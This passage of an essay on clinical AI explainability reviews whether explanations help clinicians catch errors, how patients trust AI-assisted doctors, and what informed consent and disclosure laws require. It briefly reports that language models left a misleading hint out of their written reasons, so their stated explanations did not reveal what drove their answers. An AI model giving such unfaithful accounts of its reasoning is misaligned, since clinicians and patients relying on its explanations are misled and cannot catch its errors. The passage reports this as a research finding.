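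### When explanations help people catch errors

An explanation is most likely to expose a mistake if it contains something the clinician can check without trusting the model. If the prostate patient's physician reads that the recommendation depends mainly on a PSA result from last Tuesday, she can ask the laboratory whether the result was reliable. But if it depends on the texture of one corner of a scan, and she can see nothing unusual there, she has no obvious way to check it.

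Sánchez gives a similar account of why AI has improved results in tasks such as finding polyps but not in open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can check a marked polyp by looking at it, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez acknowledges that no trial has tested this account directly, but it fits the asthma example, where the physician only had to look up one drug in one guideline.

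The error also has to appear in the explanation, and it did not when language models left a misleading hint out of their written reasons. This may help explain why, in some studies, explanations of wrong advice lowered trust, while in others they persuaded clinicians. The reviews do not compare the studies in enough detail to confirm this.

Explanations can help only if clinicians look at them. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe, understandably, since they did not know which advice was unsafe. Some researchers have therefore designed systems that make clinicians compare alternatives. In one study of ten clinicians, the system presented evidence both for and against a diagnosis. In another, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heat map generated after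 the AI's prediction, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. These were the two studies with positive results for safety.

Ud Din and colleagues think that examples and explanations based on recognisable medical features are more promising than heat maps, because they prompt people to compare and deliberate. Part of their evidence is a well-designed experiment in which 118 participants preferred altered images that showed what would have changed the model's answer. The participants were not medical experts, so the result may not apply to radiologists.

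Many people recommend that clinicians form their own view before they see the AI's. This should make disagreements easier to notice, but Jackson and colleagues found one study that compared the two orders, and clinicians did better when they saw the AI's recommendation first. Seeing it first may simply have led them to follow it more, which helps when the system is accurate but hurts otherwise.

Through experience with a particular system, a physician could eventually learn which kinds of patient it gets wrong, which a single explanation cannot teach. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 HIV clinicians for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*. The clinicians described their trust as conditional and developing over time. They wanted explanations that led to an action they could take, and they gave great weight to patients' social circumstances when judging risk.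 But they were responding to a static mock-up with invented risk levels, so the study shows what they expected to need, not how they would behave.

Very few researchers have followed clinicians long enough to see whether this learning happens. Only one of the 45 studies in Jackson's review measured changes over time, and none gave clinicians feedback on how well they were using the advice. Without feedback, a radiologist who overrules the software may never find out whether that was the right decision.

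Long use of AI may also weaken the judgement clinicians need to check it. Sánchez cites a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. Before their clinics introduced AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after its introduction, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without it. The study was not randomised, and a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, physicians could become less able to overrule the system the longer they work with it, however good its explanations are.

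## How patients respond

A prostate patient may never see the software that recommended his operation. He hears about it from his doctor, so he has to judge both the software and her decision to rely on it. He might believe the software is accurate but wonder why an experienced doctor needs it, or he might distrust software in general and still follow the advice of a doctor he has known for years.

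Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) measured these attitudes separately. They asked 166 people to imagine having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot and showed them a technician at work, with or without AI. In some versions the technician made a mistake and then corrected it, so the scan always succeeded. When the researchers combined the results with those of a similar experiment on academic advising, they found that people thought less of the human expert after a mistake, even though it did no harm, but their trust in the AI that had helped correct it hardly changed. In the ultrasound experiment, participants rated the technician's expertise higher when the AI monitored the scan automatically than when the technician worked without it or had to ask for its help. However, they were judging the quality of a scan, and accepting a recommendation for surgery is a much bigger step for a patient.

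### The belief that software overlooks the individual

The best-known experiments on patients' attitudes predate the common use of chatbots. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) reported that people were less likely to use a health service, and would pay less for it, if software provided it instead of a human. The researchers traced this to a belief that software is less able than a person to allow for someone's individual characteristics and circumstances, which they called uniqueness neglect. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted AI more. The resistance disappeared when the AI's care was framed as personalised, when it was for somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision.

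The belief is partly right. A model may use more of the prostate patient's record than his physician could, but it has no information that the record leaves out, such as how much he would mind being incontinent. If his physician can offer him only figures about 40,000 other men, he will naturally suspect that nobody has considered his case. But since a change of framing removed the resistance, a company could probably win patients over by calling its software personalised, whether or not it was.

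Researchers have disagreed about how strong the resistance is. In three of the experiments, participants compared a human provider with an AI provider on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the AI. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) pointed out in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* that the average was above 4 whenever the AI had the better record.

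| Service | AI somewhat better than the human | AI much better than the human |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Emergency triage | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Surgery to implant a pacemaker | 5.25 | 5.48 |

Accuracy had a larger effect on ratings than whether the second provider was a human or an AI. The effect size, which measures how much of the variation in ratings a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside, was between 0.45 and 0.48 for accuracy and between 0.13 and 0.22 for the type of provider.

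In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied that they had claimed people count automation against a provider and weigh it with accuracy and price, not that people always reject AI. In another of their experiments, participants chose among providers that differed in all three respects, and automation mattered slightly more than accuracy. However, accuracy ranged only from 81% to 87%, and it would probably have mattered more if the range had been wider. Participants also varied so much that a fair number probably had no objection to the automated provider.

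The two sides largely agree about the data. In the pacemaker ratings, participants on average favoured the AI when it had fewer complications. But the American Association for Physician Leadership's *AI Can Outperform Doctors. So Why Don't Patients Trust It?*, written by members of the research team, told doctors the opposite, that patients preferred a human even at a greater risk of a surgical complication.

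Later studies have found similar resistance. *The effect of subjective understanding on patients’ trust* reports an experiment in which about 140 people rated their trust in a hospital pharmacy service that prepares drugs for drips. Average trust was 5.76 when humans ran the service and 4.79 when AI did, a large difference for a task that calls for little personal judgement. The review *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* cites research in which patients trusted physicians much more than AI, even after learning that a human was more likely to make a biased error. In two other studies it covers, patients thought AI could not learn from past mistakes the way a person can. If the prostate patient shares that view, he may forgive his physician for an error but never trust the software again after it makes one.

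### Why doctors seem easier to understand

A patient who objects that he cannot understand the software may be assuming that he understands his doctor. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) tested that assumption in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, though their research predates today's chatbots. According to Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020), participants rated how well they understood how a dermatologist or an algorithm examines skin scans for cancer. They then explained the process in writing and rated their understanding again. Ratings fell significantly for the dermatologist but not for the algorithm. Participants had overestimated how well they understood the dermatologist, but already knew they did not understand the algorithm.

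Across five experiments with 2,699 participants, Cadario and colleagues found that people were more reluctant to use an algorithm than a doctor because they felt they understood the algorithm less. When participants saw a simple diagram of how the algorithm assesses a mole, this gap in willingness disappeared in one experiment and roughly halved in another. The researchers also ran Google ads for a skin cancer app, and people saw the ads 14,013 times. When the ad said only that the algorithm checked whether moles were cancerous, 3.3% of people clicked. The share rose to 6.4% when the ad added that the algorithm did this by comparing the moles' shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles.

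Clicking on an advertisement is real behaviour, which most research on this subject does not measure, but it commits nobody to anything. The explanations described how the program works in general, in the same words for everyone, and did not tell people why it had classed their own mole as dangerous. They worked by making people feel that they understood the program, and a plausible description that misrepresented it might have worked equally well.

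The illusion does not make patients wrong to prefer doctors. Someone who does not know how dermatologists think can still ask a dermatologist why she is worried about a particular mole and what would change her mind. The prostate patient complains that he cannot ask the software such questions, and a diagram of how it works would not help.

### Accuracy or an explanation

Surveys that only ask whether people want explanations are not very informative, because explanations sound good and people give up nothing by asking for them. Two studies instead made people choose between explanation and accuracy, and their results seem to contradict each other.

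Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, surveyed 1,027 Danish adults, a sample designed to represent the population. Each person made 12 choices among three imaginary hospital AI systems that differed in six features, and could reject all three. This method, a choice-based conjoint survey, uses these choices to estimate how much each version of a feature adds to or subtracts from a system's appeal. A feature's importance is roughly the gap in appeal between its best and worst versions, as a share of the total across all six features.

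Respondents gave the most weight to a physician's responsibility for the final decision (46.8% of the total), followed by explanation (27.3%), testing for discrimination (14.8%) and performance (6.6%). On performance and explanation alone, the average respondent found a system that was only as good as a doctor but equally explainable (−0.32 + 1.11 = 0.79) much more attractive than one that was significantly better than a doctor but offered no explanation (0.27 − 0.84 = −0.57). People with a chronic illness or a recent hospital stay gave the features much the same weights as everyone else.

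Two citizens' juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in 2019, reached the opposite result (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, 2021). In each jury, 18 members of the public spent five days questioning expert witnesses and discussing what they had heard. They then voted on which of three fully automated systems an organisation should use in each of four situations.

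| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney transplants | Job recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than human experts, full explanation | 0% | 3% | 19% | 42% |
| As accurate as human experts, partial explanation | 14% | 6% | 56% | 36% |
| More accurate than human experts, no explanation | 86% | 92% | 25% | 22% |

In the medical cases, jurors thought mainly about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. One compared a patient offered a kidney to a lottery winner, who needs to know that he has won but not the order in which the balls came up. For recruitment and criminal justice, jurors put more weight on explanations because rejected applicants and offenders could learn from them, and because they expected the data to be more biased. The witnesses may have influenced this difference. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, but the witnesses for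 the other cases were people who would use the systems, such as recruiters, rather than people subject to the systems' decisions.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because their participants faced different trade-offs. Every system in the Danish survey was at least as good as a doctor, so respondents could choose a full explanation without accepting worse care than a doctor's. The jurors could have one only by accepting a system that made more mistakes than human experts. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that performance would probably have mattered more if some of their systems had been worse than physicians. A patient can consistently prefer an explanation to extra accuracy and still not want one from a system that is worse than a doctor.

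The situations also differ, so the jurors' votes on the stroke and kidney cases are weak evidence of what the prostate patient would want. A person having a stroke needs treatment within hours, and a patient offered a matching kidney has usually been hoping for one, so neither has much use for the system's reasons. The prostate patient has time to weigh two reasonable options. Even in the kidney case, the jurors expected a doctor to deliver the decision and answer questions about it.

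A conjoint survey can estimate the preferences of a whole population, but most respondents will have thought about the subject for only a few minutes. A jury shows what people conclude after hearing the evidence, and why, but 36 people are too few to represent a country. Before the hearings, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were not very comfortable, or not at all comfortable, with leaving more decisions entirely to automated systems. Most jurors later voted for the unexplained system in the medical cases. The evidence may have changed their minds, although the two questions were not the same.

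A more recent survey of dermatology patients, by Haggenmüller and colleagues, produced a result closer to the Danish one. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports that explainability had 26.6% of the weight and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. Among patients who had used AI before, the figures were 29.5% and 16.0%, so familiarity did not make explanations seem less important. In the survey, 41.6% said they would not rely on a system if neither they nor their clinician could trace how it reached its decisions.

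In *Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts* (2023), Holm, Ploug and colleagues suggest that the features patients prefer can be seen as protecting their interests. If so, people may want an explanation mainly as a safeguard against mistakes, and may ask for it less when they have good evidence that the system makes fewer mistakes than a doctor.

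### When the doctor uses AI

In Longoni's experiments, resistance disappeared when AI supported a human instead of replacing one, but later studies found lower trust even then. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 2,280 participants read identical medical advice attributed to a physician, to AI or to both. They rated it less reliable and less empathetic when told that AI had any part in it. In the US experiment in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, merely mentioning that a doctor used AI lowered people's trust in that doctor and their intention to seek help. Trust was highest when the doctor explicitly renounced AI. The pattern was much the same across age, sex, education and political party.

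Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, suspected that patients care more about how a doctor uses AI than about whether she uses it. In the first of two experiments, 489 people in Germany imagined being patients in four eye consultations, including an emergency and a routine screening. For some, the doctor used no AI. For others, the AI either only highlighted features on retinal images or also suggested a diagnosis, which the doctor reviewed before making the final decision.

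On a seven-point scale, average trust in the decision was 5.28 without AI, 5.37 when the AI highlighted features and 5.00 when it suggested a diagnosis. People in the last group also found the doctor less trustworthy and were more worried that she would overlook their individual circumstances, so people seem to transfer some of their suspicion of software to the doctor who uses it. That second effect was no longer significant when the researchers included participants who had misremembered how the doctor used AI.

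Many participants wrote that an AI's suggestion might sway the doctor. The second experiment, with 570 people, therefore also varied whether the doctor made her own assessment before looking at the AI's output.

| How the doctor used AI | Trust in the decision | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| AI highlighted features, doctor saw everything together | 5.51 | 5.89 |
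| AI highlighted features, doctor made her own assessment first | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| AI suggested a diagnosis, doctor saw everything together | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| AI suggested a diagnosis, doctor made her own assessment first | 5.35 | 5.67 |

Trust was significantly lower when the doctor saw the AI's suggested diagnosis together with the images than in any other group. The suggestion did not significantly reduce trust when the doctor made a diagnosis first. One participant found the AI reassuring "only because the doctors stated their diagnosis beforehand".

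The participants worried about automation bias, and the experiments on radiologists suggest they had good reason to. But the order that reassures patients may not produce the best decisions, since the one comparison in Jackson and colleagues' review favoured the opposite order. Patients also have to take the doctor's word for which order she followed.

These differences are modest, at most about two-thirds of a point. The participants were mostly women, averaged about 25 years old, and were imagining eye conditions, two of which mainly affect older people. The consultations also left out what the AI had found and whether the doctor agreed with it, which can matter a great deal. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* (2026) describes an online consultation with "Dr. Alex", a simulated doctor, and an AI chatbot. Participants had more confidence in the doctor's recommendation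 when the chatbot agreed with it. When the chatbot disagreed, they saw the medicine as more uncertain and the doctor as lazier. Both effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex humanlike.

### What changes people's choices

Trust and willingness to act did not change together in the German experiments. In the first, the kind of AI support did not significantly affect people's willingness to follow the advice. In the second, people were less willing when the doctor saw a suggested diagnosis together with the images, but only compared with the two groups whose AI just highlighted features.

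Schaffernak and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Every consultation ended with a worrying result that called for action, and people may accept treatment to be safe even when they are uneasy about how the doctor reached her decision. The researchers cite a study by Detjen and colleagues in which people trusted AI readings of mammograms less than physicians' readings but were still willing to have a biopsy if the AI recommended one. The prostate patient might likewise agree to surgery because he is frightened of the cancer, even if he has little trust in the system, but he might need more trust to accept advice to wait. A missing explanation could therefore lead some patients to accept treatment they do not need, although nobody in these experiments had to weigh surgery against waiting.

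What people say they want also differs from what affects their choices. In a 2023 US study, patients from diverse backgrounds chose between a human doctor and AI in written scenarios, and about 52% chose the human, according to Medical Xpress' *Would you trust an AI doctor?* (2023). *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* reports that more people chose the AI if it was proven to be more accurate or if their own doctor nudged them towards it. A doctor's promise to explain the AI's advice and take it into account in the treatment decision made no difference, which surprised the researchers.

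This is some of the most direct evidence that explanations matter less to patients' choices than surveys suggest. But participants received only the promise of an explanation, combined with a promise that the doctor would make the final decision. Hearing a good reason, or finding that the doctor had none to give, might have affected them quite differently.

*People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people found health advice more credible from a nurse than from AI, but how intuitive the advice was often mattered more. Intuitiveness is a poor guide to quality. In research described in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025), people could not tell unlabelled AI-generated answers from doctors' answers. They preferred the AI's answers overall and rated even its low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors'.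 Patients may therefore trust software too much when its answers are well written, even if they trust it too little when they know it is involved.

More technical detail may not correct either mistake. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) cites research suggesting that too much detail overwhelms patients, who then defer to the doctor. Ankolekar proposes checking whether patients can say afterwards what the system recommended, how confident it was, where it is known to perform badly and what the alternatives are.

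Patients may also be judging the hospital as much as the software or the doctor. Researchers at the University of Michigan concluded from a survey that public acceptance may depend on visible safeguards and demonstrated effectiveness. Michigan Medicine's *The algorithm will see you now?* reports that many respondents were comfortable with AI as a tool but not with AI making decisions on its own. Patients cannot inspect a hospital's safeguards, so they have to trust it to have tested the system and to watch for errors.

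No participant in these experiments was deciding about their own operation. The pacemaker ratings come closest, but they came from people who were imagining the surgery and had been shown the complication rates. A man who has prostate cancer is likely to be frightened, to discuss the decision with his family and to see his physician more than once. He may follow her advice whatever she says about the software, or he may press much harder for a reason than any survey respondent would. To find out, researchers would have to follow patients through real decisions about surgery, compare those given a usable reason with those given only success rates, and ask them again once they were living with the result.

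## Informed consent when no one can give the reason

In law and in medical ethics, a patient's agreement to an operation counts as valid consent only if the doctor has first told the patient enough about it. Courts worked out how much doctors must tell patients long before doctors began to take advice from software.

### What a doctor has to disclose

In the early 1960s, American courts began holding doctors liable for failing to tell patients about a treatment's risks and benefits. As Cohen explains, the states are now split roughly evenly between two standards. Under the professional standard, a doctor must disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose in similar circumstances. The reasonable-patient standard comes from *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), in which a surgeon operated on a young man for back pain without telling him that the surgery could paralyse him. A federal appeals court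 held that doctors must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant when deciding whether to have the treatment.

British courts used a professional standard until 2015, when the UK Supreme Court decided *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk because she thought that serious harm to the baby was unlikely and that women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

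The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The court added that the information must be comprehensible, and that bombarding a patient with technical detail does not fulfil the duty.

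These standards mainly cover risks and alternatives. None explicitly requires a doctor to explain how she reached her recommendation, which is what the prostate patient wants to know.

### The argument that consent fails

The case against opaque AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A patient gives informed consent only if he understands what is material to his decision.
2. The reason for a recommendation is material to that decision.
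3. If the recommendation comes from an opaque model, no one can give him the reason.
4. Therefore he cannot give informed consent to what it recommends.

Klincewicz and Frank (2019), in *Consequences of unexplainable machine learning for the notions of a trusted doctor*, imagine a doctor who answers questions about a treatment only with predictions of success or failure. In their view, a patient who asks why the predictions are so high or so low and gets no answer cannot give informed consent. They think an opaque system is just like that doctor. They also mention a question doctors use to check a patient's understanding: "Why do you think your doctor has recommended this treatment?" The prostate patient could only reply that a computer had advised it. *Informed consent and bioethical advances in clinical settings* takes the strictest position, that explainability is essential to every medical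 procedure because every procedure involves consent.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the demand for understanding is too strong. Cohen cites research in which most patients did not understand the information their doctors gave them, even after well-designed efforts, and many who did understand it were reluctant to use it. If consent required patients to understand every material fact, very few operations would have valid consent. A more realistic requirement is that the doctor offer the material facts in a form the patient could follow. The prostate physician cannot meet even this weaker requirement, because she cannot offer the model's reason in any form.

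### Is the reason material?

Cohen doubts that American courts would treat a doctor's use of AI as material to informed consent. A doctor's recommendation may draw on vague memories of a lecture, what other doctors did during her training, a recent journal article and how her last 30 patients fared. The law does not require her to mention all this, and most patients would find it odd if she did. If AI software is just another input, she does not have to mention it either, let alone explain it.

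Cohen tests this with the example of a doctor who consults a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Any reasonable patient would want to know about that, but Cohen thinks the main objection is that the doctor has no grounds for believing the toy works. She can have grounds for believing an AI system works even if she does not understand it, as she can for a drug whose mechanism nobody knows.

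Software might also resemble a substitute doctor. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a New Jersey patient had asked a particular urologist to remove his kidney stones, but two colleagues operated while that urologist was off duty. The state's supreme court held that a patient has a right to know who will operate. The prostate patient could argue that he, too, asked for his physician's judgement and received a program's instead. Cohen finds this argument more persuasive the more automatically the doctor adopts the program's output. However, the New Jersey case was about who performed an operation, and courts have rarely had to consider who recommended one.

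An opaque system can also be compared to a doctor with a conflict of interest. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor removed a patient's spleen without disclosing his plan to develop a cell line from it. The California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose personal interests that may affect their medical judgement. An opaque system affects judgement too, but hospitals usually adopt one to help patients. The comparison would be much closer if a hospital had bought the system to save money and it steered patients towards cheaper treatment.

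Cohen concludes that US doctors are generally not liable for failing to tell patients about AI. He sees a stronger case for liability if a doctor misleads a patient who asks, if the system effectively makes the decision, if it serves some goal other than the patient's health, or if the doctor has no good grounds for thinking it accurate. Even then, a patient who sued would have to show that an undisclosed risk had come about, and that he or a prudent person in his position would have decided differently had he known. If the operation left the prostate patient incontinent, he would struggle to show either, because his physician had warned him about incontinence and, in experiments, people have often been willing to follow AI-supported advice they did not fully trust.

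The patient might have a slightly stronger claim in Britain. By asking for the reason, he has told his physician that it matters to him, and the test in *Montgomery* includes what matters to the particular patient. But a court would first have to accept that the chance of the software being wrong about him is a risk of the treatment.

Medical ethics can require more than the law. In 1989 the physician and philosopher Howard Brody proposed that consent is informed when the doctor has made her basic thinking transparent to the patient, in effect by reasoning aloud in words he understands, and has then answered his questions. By this standard the prostate physician would have to mention the software. Cohen is unsure whether she would also have to explain its output. It might be enough to say that she relied on a system nobody can explain, or she might also have to give her reasons for relying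 on it. If Brody's standard requires her to say how the system reached its conclusion, she can never meet it when she relies on an opaque model.

*Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* offers a good reason not to require clinicians to explain a model's prediction. Knowing why a model made a prediction is different from knowing that the patient will benefit if the clinician uses it. On this view, a clinician can satisfy the requirements of consent by telling the patient how researchers evaluated the system and how its prediction is being used.

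The patient mainly needs a justification for surgery. An explanation of the model's output becomes material to consent when it affects that justification. For example, any reasonable patient would want to know if the recommendation depended on a PSA result that the laboratory had since withdrawn. If the model is opaque, the physician may be unable to tell whether the recommendation has a problem like this.

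### Can anyone give a reason?

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications that argued for or against requiring explanations, and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. They object that many of the arguments in favour assume that doctors rely on AI alone. The prostate physician also has a scan, a biopsy report and her training. If she would have recommended surgery without the software, she can give her real reasons in full.

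The difficult case is when the software changed the doctor's mind. Suppose she had intended to recommend active surveillance, but the software recommended surgery. Klincewicz and Frank expect doctors in this position to offer, at best, a rationalisation after the fact. The one honest reason she can give, if there is evidence for it, is that the system tends to be right more often than she is. That doesn't explain why this man in particular should have surgery.

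Blackman and Veerapen compare opaque AI with idiopathic conditions, which have no known cause, and with diagnoses by exclusion, which doctors reach by ruling out everything else. Patients consent to treatment in both situations. For example, a man with idiopathic scarring of the lungs can agree to take a drug for it even though nobody can tell him why his lungs scarred.

This refutes the claim that consent always requires a complete explanation. But the man's doctor can show him the scarring on a scan and list the other diseases she ruled out. She knows why she believes he has the illness, even though she doesn't know what caused it. A physician relying on an opaque model may not know what supports the diagnosis. The comparison would be fairer if a doctor diagnosed the scarring but couldn't say what had led her to it. Most patients would want another opinion in that case.

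The University of Richmond's *Can AI Be Your Doctor — and Should It Be?* (2025) summarises the philosopher Sam Director's distinction between two kinds of consent. In first-order consent, the patient can learn the clinical reasoning behind the diagnosis and the recommendation. In higher-order consent, the patient may not learn how the AI reached its conclusion but does learn how reliable the AI is. Director accepts that something is missing when the reasoning is unavailable, but argues that higher-order consent is compatible with opaque AI and morally worthwhile in its own right.

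People already consent similarly when they accept a surgeon's advice because of her reputation. But such consent works only if the information about reliability is correct and relevant. The system's overall success rate of 90%, for example, would mislead the prostate patient. The system disagreed with physicians in his case, so he would learn more from knowing how often it had been right in such disagreements.

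The patient also has to know which kind of consent he is giving. If he believes his physician found something worrying on his scan, when she is relying on the software's track record, he has given neither kind, because he does not have the clinical reasons and has not agreed to go without them.

For now, a patient who insists on clinical reasons can look for a doctor who works without the software. Cohen imagines a future in which almost no doctors do. Patients could still refuse treatment, but they might be unable to get it without the software. This does not trouble him if the software improves results, since nobody has a right to an outdated test. Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2026), in *When is it safe to introduce an AI system into healthcare?*, also doubt that patients will always have an alternative, because interpretable versions of large language models may be impossible to build.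 They propose a practical procedure for deciding when it is ethical to use an opaque system.

### Values hidden in the recommendation

Which treatment a man should have depends on what he cares about, so even a perfectly accurate forecast cannot determine it. Rosalind McDougall's *Computer knows best?* (2019) examines this problem in Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with cancer specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. The system used medical research and the patient's record to rank treatments for an oncologist to consider. McDougall argues that if the value judgements in such a system are fixed and hidden, medicine could drift back towards paternalism, with software deciding what is best for the patient. IBM sold much of its health-data business in 2022, but the argument applies to any system that ranks treatments.

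Based on the ProtecT trial's figures, a system that ranked prostate cancer treatments by survival alone would put surgery first, even though chance could explain the small difference in deaths. A system that ranked them by continence would put monitoring first by a wide margin. Either ranking could be correct by its own measure, but a patient who sees only "surgery recommended" cannot tell that someone has weighed survival against continence for him.

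A simple cut-off contains a value judgement too. Suppose that surgery would do an amount of good, B, for a man with aggressive cancer, and an amount of harm, H, to a man without it, who would risk the side effects for nothing. If a man's chance of having aggressive cancer is p, surgery is the better choice when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. The right cut-off is therefore

H / (H + B).

The invented prostate system recommends surgery when a man's risk is above 60%. That cut-off is right for a man who thinks an unnecessary operation is one and a half times as bad as missing a necessary one. A man who dreads incontinence might think it three times as bad, which would make his cut-off 75%. Another man, who could not bear to live with an untreated cancer, might think an unnecessary operation a quarter as bad as a missed one, which would make his cut-off 20%. If both men have a 64% risk, the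 system will recommend surgery to both, and that recommendation will be wrong by the values of the man who dreads incontinence.

Whoever chose the 0.6 cut-off could explain why, and the company could instead let each patient's answers set his own. A model trained to copy doctors' past treatment choices would be much harder to correct. It would learn whatever balance those doctors struck between survival and continence, but that balance would be spread through its parameters, where nobody could find and change it.

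In *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021), the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue more broadly that once AI systems are more accurate than doctors, doctors will have a professional obligation to align their verdicts with the software's. If the software is opaque, they argue, doctor and patient will then be unable to deliberate together about the verdict, because neither will have the information they need. Bjerring later co-wrote the defence of post hoc explanations with Hatherley, which suggests one way to provide some of that information.

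Both arguments are weaker for a system that lists the likely results of each treatment, because doctor and patient remain free to weigh its advice against the patient's wishes. They are less free when the system recommends a single treatment, since doctors tend to defer to software and, as Cohen notes, an insurer may refuse to pay for anything else. A doctor obliged to accept the software's estimate of a patient's risk is also not necessarily obliged to accept its choice of treatment. Bjerring and Busch's argument is therefore strongest for systems that combine the risk estimate and the choice of treatment in a single output.

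Human doctors have hidden values too. In 2000, Floyd Fowler and colleagues surveyed American specialists about cancers confined to the prostate. Among urologists, who perform the surgery, 93% preferred surgery, while 72% of radiation oncologists considered surgery and radiotherapy equally good. But a patient can guess that a surgeon may favour surgery, and can ask a radiation oncologist for a second opinion. The patient has no such clue about the values built into a program, and a second hospital may use the same one.

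Options that the software leaves out are the hardest to notice. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors' professional judgement determines which alternatives are reasonable enough to discuss. If a doctor let software choose those alternatives, a patient might never hear of the treatment he would have preferred.

McDougall calls for "value-flexible" AI rather than for hospitals to give up on such systems. It would respond to each patient's values and treatment goals and could prompt a conversation about them. Cohen suggests that a doctor and patient might change some of the facts or settings together and see whether the recommendation changes. Doctors already use online calculators to estimate very premature babies' chances from details such as sex and whether the mother received steroids. Cohen worries, though, that trying out changes this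 way could soothe patients without answering their concerns, and that few doctors would have the time.

### What the physician could truthfully say

Suppose that the software did change the physician's mind, and that she has checked how well it performs in her own clinic. She might tell the prostate patient:

> "I use a computer program that estimates how likely a prostate cancer is to spread. From your scan and biopsy, I thought we could keep watching yours, but the program recommends surgery, and that's the main reason I'm raising it. Neither I nor the company can tell you what in your record led to that. I tried entering a lower PSA result and it still recommended surgery, so the recommendation doesn't depend on that test alone. About half the men here for whom it recommends surgery have a cancer that would spread within ten years if we only watched it. The program doesn't take into account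 how you feel about side effects. In a large trial, the cancer spread over 15 years in about five fewer men in every hundred assigned to surgery than in every hundred assigned to monitoring. Very few men in either group died of it. After 12 years, about 13 more in every hundred in the surgery group were using pads for leaking urine, and surgery also made erection problems more common in the earlier years. Most of the men in the trial had low-risk cancers, so if yours is aggressive, surgery might help you more. You could have the operation now or carry on with regular tests. I'd suggest another biopsy before you choose."

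The doctor originally recommended surgery, but her reasons, stated honestly, support a biopsy first. Having to state them aloud could therefore improve her advice as well as the patient's consent.

The doctor could not truthfully tell the patient that the program's confidence in his case is 90%, or that it recommends surgery because of the size of his tumour, unless she had a faithful explanation showing this. She also could not present the scan as her reason. If she had favoured surgery all along, she could leave out most of the first paragraph and talk about the scan instead.

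The patient knows that no one can tell him why the model gave its output, and he has most of what he needs to choose between surgery and waiting. If he agrees to an operation, it is hard to say that his consent is invalid. Opacity is a much stronger objection when a physician hides the lack of an explanation, or has no evidence that the system works for patients like hers.

### What disclosure laws add

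Consent law requires physicians to discuss side effects and alternatives. However, the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* observed in April 2025 that informed consent law in many jurisdictions, including the United States, did not explicitly require doctors to disclose AI use.

Some American states have since begun to require this disclosure. Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to tell their patients. The law expressly includes recommendations on a course of treatment based on the patient's record, so it fits the prostate case closely. But the physician only has to disclose that she used AI, which she could do in one sentence.

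California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics that use generative AI to write messages about a patient's condition to label those messages and tell the patient how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed are exempt. The law does not apply when a physician talks to her patient herself, and it does not require anyone to give reasons for a recommendation.

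European law comes closer to requiring explanations. According to Ankolekar, the EU's AI Act requires those who use high-risk systems to give the people affected clear and meaningful explanations of the resulting decisions, and many medical systems will count as high-risk. However, Article 86, which creates this right, covers only the uses listed in one annex to the Act. That list includes emergency triage, but most diagnostic software is high-risk because it is a medical device, so it falls outside the article. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

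Patients may also be able to seek an explanation under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind decisions "based solely on automated processing". But Ankolekar points out that most medical AI falls outside this rule because a clinician usually makes the final decision, so the human oversight that is supposed to protect patients may take away their claim to an explanation.

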